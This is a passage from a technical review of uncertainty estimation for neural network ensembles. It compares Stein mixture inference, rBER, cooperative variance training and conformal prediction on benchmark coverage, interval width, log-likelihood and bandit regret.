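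Rønning and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, using a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo called NUTS on nine UCI data sets. NUTS had the best or joint-best log-likelihood on seven of them. But on Wine its negative log-likelihood was 27.0, compared with about 1 for every other method, and its RMSE was 1.0, compared with 0.6 or 0.7. So even the reference method gave badly wrong uncertainty on one of these benchmarks, perhaps because the sampling had not converged.

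### Stein mixture inference on the same benchmarks

Rønning and colleagues mainly tested Stein mixture inference, in which each particle represents a distribution over weights. They reported RMSE and log-likelihood but not coverage or interval width. On ordinary random splits, Stein mixture inference was about as accurate as the best single setting of the weights. SVGD was less accurate on some data sets, such as Boston, where its RMSE was 4.1 compared with 2.9.

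They also used a harder split. For each input variable, they sorted the examples by its value, trained on the two ends and tested on the middle 10%. A good method should give wider intervals in this gap, because the training data has no examples there.

The yacht results show most clearly that SVGD was overconfident. In the gap, SVGD and Stein mixture inference both had an RMSE of 1.2, but the negative log-likelihood was 194.0 for SVGD and 2.0 for Stein mixture inference. Since the errors were the same size, the difference must come from the predicted uncertainty. If SVGD had predicted a Gaussian with the same width at every input, a negative log-likelihood of 194 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.06, around 20 times too small.

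Ordinary variational inference had a better average log-likelihood in the gaps than Stein mixture inference on Boston, Concrete, Energy and Yacht, so the results do not show that Stein mixture inference is the best remedy. On Energy, ordinary variational inference scored 2.4 and Stein mixture inference 12.6 (lower is better), even though ordinary variational inference had more than twice the RMSE. Ordinary variational inference keeps the full penalty on disagreement, but its entropy term can offset that penalty.

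### Estimating the noise separately

Another recent method improves the estimate of the noise rather than changing the penalty on disagreement. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that a network has difficulty learning its prediction and the noise variance together. If it overfits, its training errors shrink towards zero and so does the estimated noise. If it overestimates the noise, the gradients become too small to correct it.

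Their method trains three networks in turn:

1. The first network learns the mean prediction, assuming that the noise is the same at every input.
2. The second network learns how the squared errors of the first vary with the input, which gives the noise variance.
3. A Bayesian network then learns the mean again, with the noise variance held fixed. Its spread gives the epistemic uncertainty.

The second and third steps can be repeated, but one repetition was enough in the experiments. The third network can be an ensemble or use another approximation to the posterior.

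On the UCI data, Yi and Bessa multiplied each method's total variance by a constant that gave 95% coverage on validation data. Test coverage close to 0.95 therefore mostly reflects this adjustment, and the useful comparison is between widths. The table compares joint training with the three-step ("cooperative") training for a Langevin method, which adds random noise to each training step. The last two columns are normalised widths, which use the full range of the target for cooperative training.

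| Data | RMSE, joint | RMSE, cooperative | Width, joint | Width, cooperative | Normalised, cooperative | Normalised, rBER(0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 5.76 | 4.70 | 20.1 | 17.7 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Boston | 3.88 | 3.64 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Wine | 0.64 | 0.63 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Power | 3.84 | 3.79 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Yacht | 1.89 | 0.87 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

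Cooperative training gave narrower intervals on four of these five data sets, mainly where it also made the predictions more accurate. Its coverage ranged from 0.93 to 0.95. On Power, its intervals were about half as wide as those of rBER(0.05), with nearly the same coverage and accuracy, which supports the suspicion that rBER's intervals there were wide where they did not need to be. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks and only Yi and Bessa rescaled their intervals.

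Rescaling could not fix a model that had failed to train. With joint training, Bayes by Backprop had an RMSE of 74 on the Concrete dataset, whose target strengths span only 80 units, and its intervals contained 10% of the test targets. Cooperative training reduced the RMSE to 5.6 and raised coverage to 92%.

### Test data that differ from the training data

Yi and Bessa also tested ensembles on images, using tasks such as counting cells and estimating the angle of a chair. The training images lack target values from the middle of the range in the "gap" versions and from the ends in the "tail" versions, but the test images include them. In the skin and aerial tasks, the test images also differ from the training images. Yi and Bessa again rescaled the intervals on validation data.

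| Task | Coverage, joint | Coverage, cooperative | Width, joint | Width, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 0.94 | 0.95 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Cells, gap | 0.75 | 0.82 | 16.7 | 25.6 |
| Cells, tail | 0.56 | 0.59 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| Chair angle | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Chair angle, gap | 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 10.1 |
| Chair angle, tail | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Skin | 0.84 | 0.86 | 728 | 934 |
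| Aerial | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1,486 | 1,569 |

Coverage was close to 0.95 only on the two tasks without a shift. Cooperative training raised coverage on most of the others, but never to 0.95. In the chair task with a gap, it raised coverage by five percentage points, but the intervals became four times as wide and the RMSE rose from 2.4 to 5.5 degrees.

With the Langevin method, joint training had a coverage of 0.93 on that task, compared with 0.77 for cooperative training. But its intervals averaged 42 degrees wide and its RMSE was 34 degrees, compared with 5.2 and 3.9 degrees for cooperative training. The higher coverage came from very wide intervals around poor predictions, much as it did for rBER(0) on the protein data.

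In another experiment, Yi and Bessa tested the epistemic uncertainty on its own. They simulated the deformation of a material 100 times for each test input, so they knew the average response almost without noise. They compared the stated and actual coverage of the epistemic intervals at ten levels, without rescaling. With 50 training sequences, the average difference was 18 percentage points for the jointly trained Langevin method and 14 for the cooperative one. With 1,000 sequences, it was about two points for both. So with enough data, the epistemic intervals were nearly right without any change to the penalty on disagreement.

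### Which findings other groups have repeated

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, Hoffmann and Elster, and the 2026 biomass study all found that intervals based on disagreement alone miss far more new observations than they should. Wang and colleagues, D'Angelo and Fortuin, and Rønning and colleagues all report that SVGD with repulsion between weights is overconfident.

Jeffares and colleagues provide the nearest independent evidence on rBER. They found that the spread rises sharply as λ approaches zero, but they did not measure interval coverage.

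Futami and colleagues found that rBER(0.05) brings coverage close to 95%. Neither Rønning and colleagues nor Yi and Bessa tested rBER, so their experiments are not evidence for or against this result. A stricter test would choose λ without using the test data, include an ordinary ensemble that learns the noise, and measure coverage again after removing each member's constant shift.

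## Whether test coverage shows that the uncertainty is right

An interval that leaves out the noise misses many new observations even when the spread is exactly right, so the meaning of Futami and colleagues' coverage figures depends on whether their intervals include noise. They don't specify this in their 2022 paper. They use the term "prediction interval", which normally means that noise is included, but judging by other numbers in the paper, they seem to have left it out.

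### What the Power intervals seem to contain

The mismatch is easy to see in the Power data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2014) contains 9,568 records of a plant's hourly output. The output spans 75.5 megawatts (MW), from 420.26 to 495.76 MW.

Suppose a method forecasts this output with a Gaussian of the same width at every input. Its average log-likelihood is highest when the Gaussian's standard deviation equals the RMSE, and the value is then

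−ln(RMSE) − ½ ln(2πe) = −ln(RMSE) − 1.42

f-SVGD's RMSE of 3.78 MW gives −2.75, exactly the log-likelihood that Futami and colleagues report for it. The 95% interval of such a Gaussian is 14.8 MW wide, a normalised width of 0.20. But the reported width is 0.07, or 5.3 MW, with a coverage of 0.43.

A Gaussian whose 95% interval is 5.3 MW wide has a standard deviation of 1.35 MW. With errors of 3.78 MW, its log-likelihood would be −5.15, so the reported width and log-likelihood cannot come from the same forecast. The simplest explanation is that only the log-likelihood includes the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.78 MW, combining it with the 1.35 MW spread gives a total standard deviation of 4.01 MW and a log-likelihood of −2.75.

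The next table shows the same calculation for f-SVGD on all six data sets. The second column gives the result if the reported interval is the whole forecast. The third gives the result if the interval contains only the spread and we add noise with a standard deviation equal to the RMSE.

| Data | Log-likelihood if the interval includes noise | Log-likelihood if it leaves noise out | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
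| Concrete | −3.22 | −2.91 | −2.85 |
| Boston | −3.50 | −2.36 | −2.34 |
| Wine | −1.14 | −0.96 | −0.89 |
| Power | −5.15 | −2.75 | −2.75 |
| Yacht | −1.79 | −0.98 | −0.81 |
| Protein | −5.96 | −2.80 | −2.70 |

The third column is closer to the reported value in every row. This calculation ignores the fact that real intervals vary in width from input to input, but that variation does not explain the gap on Power. If the widths had followed the size of the errors closely enough to explain it, the intervals would not have missed 57% of the targets.

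This is still an inference. There seems to be no public code for the 2022 experiments that would settle it, and a mistake in computing the intervals could produce the same mismatch. The other methods' results on Power also fit less neatly:

| Method | If the interval includes noise | If it leaves noise out | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-SVGD | −5.15 | −2.75 | −2.75 |
| VAR | −2.82 | −2.79 | −2.80 |
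| rBER(0.05) | −3.02 | −3.11 | −2.86 |
| Entropic loss, α = 1 | −3.21 | −3.28 | −2.74 |

VAR's figures fit both assumptions, because a forecast that is somewhat too narrow can have the same log-likelihood as one that is somewhat too wide. The figures for the last two methods fit neither, because their log-likelihoods are too good for a single Gaussian with such wide intervals, whether or not the intervals include noise.

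One possible reason is that the forecast is an average of 20 Gaussians, one for each member. If 19 members predict well and one is 40 MW away from them, the stray member lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.05, because the other 19 still provide 95% of the density. But it raises the standard deviation of the predictions to 8.7 MW, close to the 9.1 MW implied by the reported width for α = 1. This explanation is plausible because the entropic loss does little to correct stray members, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

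If the intervals leave out the noise, f-SVGD's coverage of 0.43 on Power is not evidence that the method failed. Even if a spread of 1.35 MW described the uncertainty about the function perfectly, the intervals would contain only about 52% of the recorded outputs. With the noise added, f-SVGD's intervals would contain about 96%.

The result for rBER(0.05) would also look worse. Its interval on Power corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.1 MW, while its mean prediction has an RMSE of 3.69 MW, including the noise. The members would disagree by nearly twice the total error, so their spread would greatly overstate the uncertainty about the function. Its coverage of 0.96 would then come from excess disagreement making up for the noise left out of the interval.

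### Better coverage with a worse log-likelihood

The log-likelihoods also favour f-SVGD over rBER(0.05) on all six data sets. Higher values are better:

| Data | f-SVGD | rBER(0.05) | rBER(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −2.85 | −3.06 | −3.50 |
| Boston | −2.34 | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Wine | −0.89 | −1.08 | −1.84 |
| Power | −2.75 | −2.86 | −3.95 |
| Yacht | −0.81 | −1.46 | −1.62 |
| Protein | −2.70 | −2.94 | −4.45 |

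The entries in the original table must be ordinary log-likelihoods, although the heading is "negative test log-likelihood", for which lower would be better. With errors of several megawatts, a negative log-likelihood of −2.75 on Power would require an impossibly high density at the recorded outputs. Futami and colleagues (2021) also report f-SVGD's negative log-likelihood on Power as 2.76, with the expected positive sign.

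The difference on Boston is negligible. On Yacht, the log-likelihood gap of 0.65 means that rBER(0.05) gave the true values, by geometric mean, about half the density that f-SVGD did. The higher RMSE of rBER(0.05) explains only about 0.20 of this gap. On Power, rBER(0.05) was slightly more accurate than f-SVGD but had a worse log-likelihood, so the problem must be its stated uncertainty.

Coverage and log-likelihood can move in opposite directions because coverage only measures how often targets fall inside the interval. Widening an interval never lowers its coverage, but it lowers the log-likelihood once the forecast's spread exceeds the typical size of the errors.

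This alone does not explain the Power results. If both measures came from the same Gaussian forecast, widening it from f-SVGD's reported width to that of rBER(0.05) would have raised the log-likelihood from −5.15 to about −3.02. The reported log-likelihood instead fell from −2.75 to −2.86. The log-likelihood may include noise that the intervals omit. In that case, f-SVGD's full forecast already had about the right width, and rBER(0.05)'s extra disagreement made it too wide while bringing more targets inside the spread-only interval.

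*Epistemic Uncertainty and Excess Risk in Variational Inference* (Futami, 2025) presents another objective based on this theory and reports that it estimates epistemic uncertainty significantly better than existing variational methods do.

### Errors that average coverage hides

Even intervals that include noise and contain 95% of test targets can be wrong for most inputs. Suppose half of a company's machines run indoors and half outdoors, and the errors in their forecast lifetimes have a standard deviation of 2 days for the indoor machines and 10 days for the outdoor ones. An interval of ±16.4 days for every machine contains almost all indoor lifetimes and 90% of outdoor ones, which averages to 95%. The interval is about four times too wide for the indoor machines and too narrow for the outdoor ones.

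*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes a limit of marginal coverage, which averages over inputs. A marginal test does not check coverage at any particular input or coverage of the model's parameters, and passing it does not show that the model is correct.

A simple model can also have good coverage. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) compares methods on nine regression data sets. Variational inference and Gaussian processes exceeded 95% coverage on average, and linear regression came within sampling error of it. Ensembles and dropout had low coverage that varied widely between data sets. High coverage usually came with wide intervals. Linear regression can cover most targets even where the true relationship is curved, because its noise estimate includes the straight line's errors.

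The split between noise and epistemic uncertainty can also be wrong. In the earlier machine example, the noise variance was 55 and the spread was 4, for a total of 59. A method that estimated the noise as 19 and the spread as 40 would give the same intervals and so the same coverage, but it would badly mislead someone who used the spread to decide where more data would help. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) shows that good coverage does not guarantee that either part of the estimate is correct.

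Log-likelihood does not solve this problem, because it also measures accuracy. Suppose one method has an RMSE of 7.7 days and predicts a standard deviation of 7.7 days, while another has an RMSE of 5 days but predicts a standard deviation of 3.5 days. The second has the better log-likelihood, −3.19 against −3.46, although its 95% intervals contain only about 83% of targets.

*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* gives an example from the 2016 paper that introduced Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout matched or beat the log-likelihoods of two earlier methods on all ten data sets, but it also had a lower RMSE on nine of them. The gain in log-likelihood may therefore have come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

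### A correct posterior with poor coverage

A good approximation to the posterior can have poor coverage if the model is wrong. Futami and colleagues (2021) tested this with data from the line y = x + 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 5. Their model could represent the line, but it assumed a noise standard deviation of 1. They fitted it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, to get a reference posterior, and with several particle methods using 10 particles each.

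SVGD's uncertainty was close to the reference's. VAR's was larger, and PAC²_E's was large enough that its 95% band contained most of the training points. A coverage test would therefore rank PAC²_E above the reference. With enough data, the exact posterior's interval, including the assumed noise, would contain only about 30% of new observations.

PAC²_E represented the noise missing from the model as uncertainty about the line, as in Masegosa's example of a linear model that assumed too little noise. Its RMSE was slightly worse than the reference's (5.22 against 5.09).

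*Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019) compares ten common inference methods on regression and classification, and concludes that methods designed to capture more of the posterior's structure do not necessarily approximate it well.

### Testing intervals on a known function

Simulations avoid much of this difficulty, because researchers know the true function and can check whether the interval contains it. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) does this for models of delayed effects, such as the effect of a hot day on deaths over the following weeks. It simulates four response functions 200 times each and compares its ensemble of neural networks with four spline-based or tree-based methods.

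Their intervals combine the spread between members with a Gaussian approximation to the uncertainty in each network's last layer, much like Hoffmann and Elster's widened ensembles. They tested the cumulative effect for four functions, each over the whole range of exposures, in the middle of the range and at its ends, for 12 comparisons in total. No method reached 95% coverage throughout, but theirs came closest in 11 of the 12.

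Adding the spread between members to the last-layer uncertainty raised coverage for all four functions. The test compares the intervals with the function itself, so the higher coverage is direct evidence that disagreement between members captures some of the uncertainty about the function. The result does not show that training should increase the disagreement, because the members were an ordinary ensemble with different starting weights.

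Tests of this kind still have to account for interval width and accuracy. When Helmersson and colleagues tested the effect at each delay separately, the tree-based method had the highest coverage, but also the widest intervals and larger errors. In another experiment, they replaced the smooth activation functions in their own networks, and the estimates became less accurate while coverage stayed the same or rose.

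### Decisions that depend on the spread

Another way to test epistemic uncertainty is to use it to make decisions. In a contextual bandit problem, an agent sees some information (the context), chooses an action and receives a reward, but never learns the reward the other actions would have given. It therefore has to balance choosing the action that looks best now against trying others that might turn out better.

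Thompson sampling makes this choice by drawing one function from the posterior and taking the action with the highest reward under that function. With particles, the agent picks one network at random and follows its predictions. After seeing the reward, it updates the networks and repeats the process for the next context.

Suppose five networks all predict a reward of 7 for action A, and predict 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 for action B. The mean for B is 5.2, so an agent using only the means would always choose A. Under Thompson sampling, the agent chooses B one time in five. If B's true reward is 10, the agent soon finds out. If all five networks predicted 5.2 for B, the agent would never try it. If the networks predicted −40, −20, 5, 35 and 46, the agent would choose B two times in five, which loses reward if B's true reward is 5 and the networks are slow to agree.

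Too little or too much disagreement therefore reduces the agent's rewards. The noise in individual rewards does not directly affect the agent's choice, so this test evaluates the disagreement.

Futami and colleagues ran experiments on four bandit problems in 2022, using 20 networks with two hidden layers and repeating each experiment 10 times. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible rule for choosing actions. The table shows regret divided by the regret of choosing at random, so 0 is ideal and 1 is no better than chance. "Independent" means the networks were trained without any interaction.

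| Method | Mushroom | Financial | Statlog | CoverType |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.129 | 0.791 | 0.675 | 0.610 |
| PAC²_E | 0.037 | 0.189 | 0.032 | 0.396 |
| f-SVGD | 0.043 | 0.154 | 0.010 | 0.372 |
| VAR | 0.029 | 0.155 | 0.006 | 0.291 |
| rBER(0) | 0.075 | 0.351 | 0.145 | 0.610 |
| rBER(0.01) | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.351 |
| rBER(0.05) | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.290 |

rBER(0.05) had the lowest regret on all four problems, sharing first place with rBER(0.01) on two. Its regret was about half of f-SVGD's on the first three and 22% lower on CoverType. This is better evidence for the method than its coverage, because an agent gains nothing from a spread that is simply large.

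The advantage over VAR is less clear. It is large only on Financial, and the two methods were practically equal on CoverType. The results for the four older methods are almost identical to those in the 2021 paper, so Futami and colleagues probably did not rerun them. A second version of VAR in that paper had a regret of 0.128 on Financial, still well above 0.075.

rBER(0) did worse than f-SVGD on every problem, even though its coverage on the regression data was between 0.96 and 1.00. The likely reason is that its networks disagreed so much that the agent kept trying poor actions. On Statlog its results were also very unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.223 around a mean of 0.145.

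Its CoverType result may be a copying error, because the mean of 0.610 and standard deviation of 0.051 are identical to those for independent networks. If the figure is right, removing the penalty on disagreement more than doubled the regret, which was 0.290 at λ = 0.05. Even λ = 0.01 gave a regret of 0.351.

Regret also depends on how accurate the mean predictions are, so low regret does not prove that the spread is the right size. High regret can come from either too little spread or too much. On Financial, independent networks and rBER(0) both did much worse than f-SVGD, probably because the independent networks disagreed too little and the rBER(0) networks disagreed too much.

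## Whether to change the training or correct the intervals afterwards

Regularised training is meant to give an ensemble the right spread from the start. The alternative is to train the ensemble in the ordinary way, measure on new data how far off its intervals are, and widen or narrow them accordingly. This takes much less computation than trying several values of λ, because it doesn't require training any more networks.

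### Split conformal prediction

The standard correction of this kind is split conformal prediction. For an ensemble, it works as follows:

1. Hold back n examples, the calibration set, and train the members on the rest.
2. At each held-back example, divide the absolute error of the mean prediction by the ensemble's standard deviation. The result is the example's score.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
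4. For a new input, use the mean prediction plus or minus q times the ensemble's standard deviation at that input.

Here are nine held-back machines, sorted by score:

| Ensemble's standard deviation (days) | Error (days) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.0 |

For 80% intervals, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is 4.0. The five forecasts from earlier sections have a mean of 60 days and a standard deviation of 2, which gives a corrected interval of 52 to 68 days. The usual Gaussian 80% interval extends only 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, from 57.4 to 62.6 days. Intervals calculated this way would have contained only two of the nine lifetimes in the table.

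*Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026) uses the spread between members in this way, but a total standard deviation that includes learned noise also works. The paper adds a small constant to every standard deviation so that the interval doesn't vanish where the members agree. *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data* (2026), which uses only four ensemble members, adds the median standard deviation instead. In the example, the median is 2 days, and adding it changes q to 2.0. A new machine with a standard deviation of 0.1 days then gets an interval of ±4.2 days instead of ±0.4.

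### The guarantee and its limits

*Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) explains why the method works with a simple argument about ranks. A tenth machine's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. The interval contains the machine's lifetime if its score is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 80%. This holds however badly the members are trained and whatever distribution the errors follow.

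The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The guarantee no longer applies if new inputs come from a different distribution, which is why Yi and Bessa's rescaled intervals fell short of their target coverage on the image tasks with a distribution shift.

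The guarantee is also an average over new inputs and possible calibration sets, so it may not hold for a particular input or calibration set. With nine calibration examples and an 80% target, the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 999 examples and a 95% target, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. With fewer than 19 calibration examples, a 95% interval is infinite because the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list.

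Holding data back also makes the predictions worse. Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, measured this effect for single networks with half of the training examples used for calibration. The table gives the width of the 95% intervals in the units of the target, with coverage in brackets.

| Data | Laplace approximation | Split conformal, one width | Split conformal, scaled | Approximate full conformal |
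|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 2.0 (0.91) | 4.0 (0.94) | 3.3 (0.95) | 2.4 (0.93) |
| Boston | 11.2 (0.94) | 14.5 (0.95) | 13.4 (0.95) | 12.1 (0.95) |
| Energy | 1.8 (0.93) | 2.5 (0.95) | 2.4 (0.95) | 1.9 (0.94) |
| Protein | 11.2 (0.90) | 17.2 (0.95) | 16.1 (0.95) | 13.3 (0.93) |

The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian posterior around the weights of one trained network. It uses all the data, but its coverage was too low on three of the four data sets. Both split methods had about the right coverage, with intervals up to twice as wide.

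Full conformal prediction doesn't need to set data aside for calibration, but it requires retraining the network for every new input and every possible target value. Tailor and colleagues train once and estimate the effect of retraining from the network's gradients. This gave narrow intervals on the small data sets. But because the estimate is not exact, the method loses the coverage guarantee, and its coverage on the Protein data set was two percentage points below the target.

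### Small ensembles

Conformal prediction works with any number of ensemble members, but a small ensemble may need wider intervals to reach the same coverage. Lei-Cramer, Jones and Wendelberger (2026) studied this in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models*, using a model that infers from X-ray images how unevenly the driving energy reached a nuclear fusion capsule. Their "ensembles" are repeated random draws from one generative model, not separately trained networks. They used 1,315 examples for calibration and another 1,315 for testing.

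Their own method divides each error by the spread of the true targets among the 30 most similar training images, so the number of draws affects only the mean prediction. The table gives median widths for two kinds of unevenness, with coverage in brackets.

| Method | Draws | Mode 2 | Mode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled by similar images | 3 | 0.179 (0.900) | 0.143 (0.902) |
| Scaled by similar images | 5 | 0.165 (0.898) | 0.128 (0.899) |
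| Scaled by similar images | 10 | 0.162 (0.903) | 0.117 (0.884) |
| Scaled by similar images | 30 | 0.152 (0.884) | 0.113 (0.886) |
| Scaled by the draws' spread | 30 | 0.144 (0.905) | 0.112 (0.890) |
| One width everywhere | – | 0.152 (0.898) | 0.121 (0.898) |

Going from 3 draws to 30 narrowed the intervals by 15% and 21%, while coverage stayed close to 90%. Scaling by the draws' own spread did slightly better still, but Lei-Cramer and colleagues tested it only with 30 draws. With three or five draws, the estimate of the spread would be much less reliable. All their data are simulated, and they leave testing on real fusion experiments, where the distribution may differ, to future work.

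### What a single multiplier cannot repair

*Conformal risk control for model-form uncertainty in parametric non-intrusive reduced-order models* (2026) points out that multiplying every standard deviation by the same number leaves conformal intervals unchanged. If the standard deviations double, the scores and q halve. Only the size of the spread at one input relative to another matters.

Take the company whose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2 days for indoor machines and 10 days for outdoor ones. Here are three ensembles with the same forecasts but different patterns of spread, each corrected to 95% average coverage:

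| Ensemble's standard deviation, indoor / outdoor | q | Indoor interval (coverage) | Outdoor interval (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 | 3.9 | ±3.9 (95%) | ±19.6 (95%) |
| 3 / 3 | 5.5 | ±16.4 (100%) | ±16.4 (90%) |
| 5 / 1 | 16.4 | ±82 (100%) | ±16.4 (90%) |

The first ensemble's spread is far too small, but the correction fixes this completely. The third ensemble's spread is largest where its forecasts are most accurate, so its indoor intervals are about 20 times wider than they need to be. Ignoring its spread would give better intervals. Using a separate q for indoor and outdoor machines would also help, but only because the company knows which group each machine belongs to.

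The best argument for changing the training is that the members generally have to disagree more where their predictions are likely to be further off. A training objective or a repulsive force can change where the members disagree, but multiplying the interval widths afterwards cannot.

It is less clear that λ does this. In linear regression with a broad prior, λ rescales the function's variance equally at every input, so a conformal correction based on the spread alone would give the same intervals for every λ. In neural networks, a small λ may make the pattern worse, because it preserves more of the members' initial disagreement.

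The pattern of uncertainty is also often right without special training. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found this for the noise variances that single networks learn. Large networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so the learned variances shrank towards zero, but the variances often kept the right order. For one molecular property, multiplying all variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data, improved the negative log-likelihood from 212 to −2.28. A more flexible correction, which can rescale the variances nonlinearly but not change their order, was generally no better and sometimes overfitted.

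### Calibration penalties against recalibration

*A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) is the largest direct comparison of training penalties with later corrections. It covers 57 data sets of 135 to 50,000 examples. The models are single networks, and most of the penalties directly target miscalibration on the training data. Such a penalty grows, for example, if only 70% of the training targets fall below the forecasts' 80% quantiles. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about rBER, which penalises disagreement.

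The main correction was quantile recalibration. If 70% of held-out targets fall below the predicted 80% quantile, the method relabels it as the 70% quantile. Dheur and Ben Taieb prove that one version of this method is a special case of conformal prediction and has the same kind of guarantee.

Both approaches reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual frequencies, but the corrections reduced it significantly more. The penalties usually did better on the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards forecasts that are both accurate and narrow. This is partly because the researchers only allowed penalty strengths that worsened the score by at most 10% on validation data. They set this limit because stronger penalties improved calibration but harmed the other measures.

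Combining a penalty with a correction did not significantly improve calibration, and it worsened both the ranked probability score and the log-likelihood. A penalty that makes the uncorrected forecast look well calibrated can evidently make the correction less effective.

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman's earlier comparison, *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021), included ensembles and Bayesian methods. Performance varied widely between data sets, and conformal prediction could correct methods that did poorly on their own.

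### Learning the variance after training

A correction can also change how the uncertainty varies between inputs if it learns a new variance for each one. Jordahn and colleagues train a network to predict the mean, freeze it, and then use its errors on held-out data to fit a small linear model that predicts the variance from the outputs of the network's hidden layers. Because the network has not trained on the held-out examples, its errors there are realistic, and the variance cannot collapse as it does on the training data.

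They tested two versions, one that uses all layers at once and one that averages the forecasts from a separate model for each layer. The 13 targets were ten molecular properties, people's ages in photographs, house prices and the release years of songs. The table shows results for 95% intervals, with widths relative to a conformal interval of constant width. The last column ranks nine methods by interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty when the true value falls outside it.

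| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Median width | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, one width | 0.949 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.2 |
| Conformal, scaled by learned variance | 0.947 | 1.11 | 0.85 | 4.0 |
| Joint training, variance rescaled | 0.958 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 5.8 |
| Variance model, all layers | 0.932 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.6 |
| Variance model, average over layers | 0.968 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.8 |

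The all-layers version ranked best, but its coverage was about two points short, which partly explains its narrower intervals. When Jordahn and colleagues used the test data to adjust its intervals to exactly 95% coverage, which nobody could do in practice, the mean width rose to 0.96 and the median to 0.81. A conformal correction would restore the coverage guarantee.

The method needs little held-out data. With only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, the version that averages over layers beat the jointly trained networks on one molecular property. The method also works for networks that take too much compute to retrain, such as two chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules.

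This weakens the argument for acting during training, but only for inputs like the held-out ones. A variance model has no examples of errors in gaps between the data, where disagreement between ensemble members can still indicate that a prediction is unreliable. The variance model also estimates the total error without separating noise from uncertainty about the function.

### Resampling the training data

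Variational bagging changes the data and keeps the objective the same. In *Variational bagging*, Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025) draw several new data sets from the original at random with replacement, run variational inference on each, and average the resulting distributions. The variance of the averaged distribution is the average variance of the separate fits plus the variance of their means. The second term reflects how much the fit changes from sample to sample, including the effect of noise that the model leaves out.

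Suppose again that the unknown is a constant with a broad prior, measured 20 times. The model assumes a noise variance of 4, but the true value is 13. Variational inference gives the constant a variance of 4/20 = 0.20, when it should be 13/20 = 0.65. With resamples of 20 measurements, bagging adds these two variances and gives 0.85. Larger resamples reduce both parts, and 26 measurements per resample bring the total down to about 0.65. Fan and colleagues provide a formula that estimates the required resample size from the variances with and without bagging.

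They also prove that, as the amount of data grows, bagging recovers correlations between parameters that a mean-field q ignores. The proof assumes a single best setting of the parameters, but a network with interchangeable hidden units has more than one.

For neural networks, the evidence comes from six simulations in which the noise had heavier tails than the model assumed. The 95% intervals from plain variational inference covered 92.9% to 93.8% of the observations. Bagging with ten resamples, each twice the size of the original data, raised coverage to between 94.6% and 95.7%. This is a mild test, because the original shortfall was only about two points and the researchers measured coverage on the same observations they used for fitting. They did not report interval widths.

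The result is consistent with Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' finding that resampling made deep ensembles worse. Resamples of twice the original size contain about 86% of the distinct training examples, well above the share in ordinary bagging. Each of Fan and colleagues' fits also has its own width, unlike a member of an ordinary ensemble.

### Choosing a method and combining them

| Method | Held-out data | Extra training | Can correct | Main weakness |
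|---|---|---|---|---|
| rBER(λ) | to choose λ | M networks for each λ | size of the spread, perhaps its pattern | no coverage guarantee |
| Split conformal | to find q | none | average coverage | keeps a wrong pattern |
| Variance model | to fit the model | one small linear model | size and pattern of errors on familiar inputs | unreliable on unfamiliar inputs |
| Variational bagging | none | one network per resample | variance that a wrong noise model understates | little evidence for networks |

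Conformal prediction is the obvious method to try first for intervals around new observations, because it needs little computation and is the only method in the table that guarantees average coverage.

A conformal correction does not give the uncertainty about the function, because the held-out targets contain noise. In the machine example, it would multiply the members' standard deviation of 2 days by about 7.5 to get 95% intervals. Those intervals are right for the next failure date but nearly four times too wide for the function. For decisions that depend on the spread itself, as in the bandit problems, the spread has to come from training or resampling.

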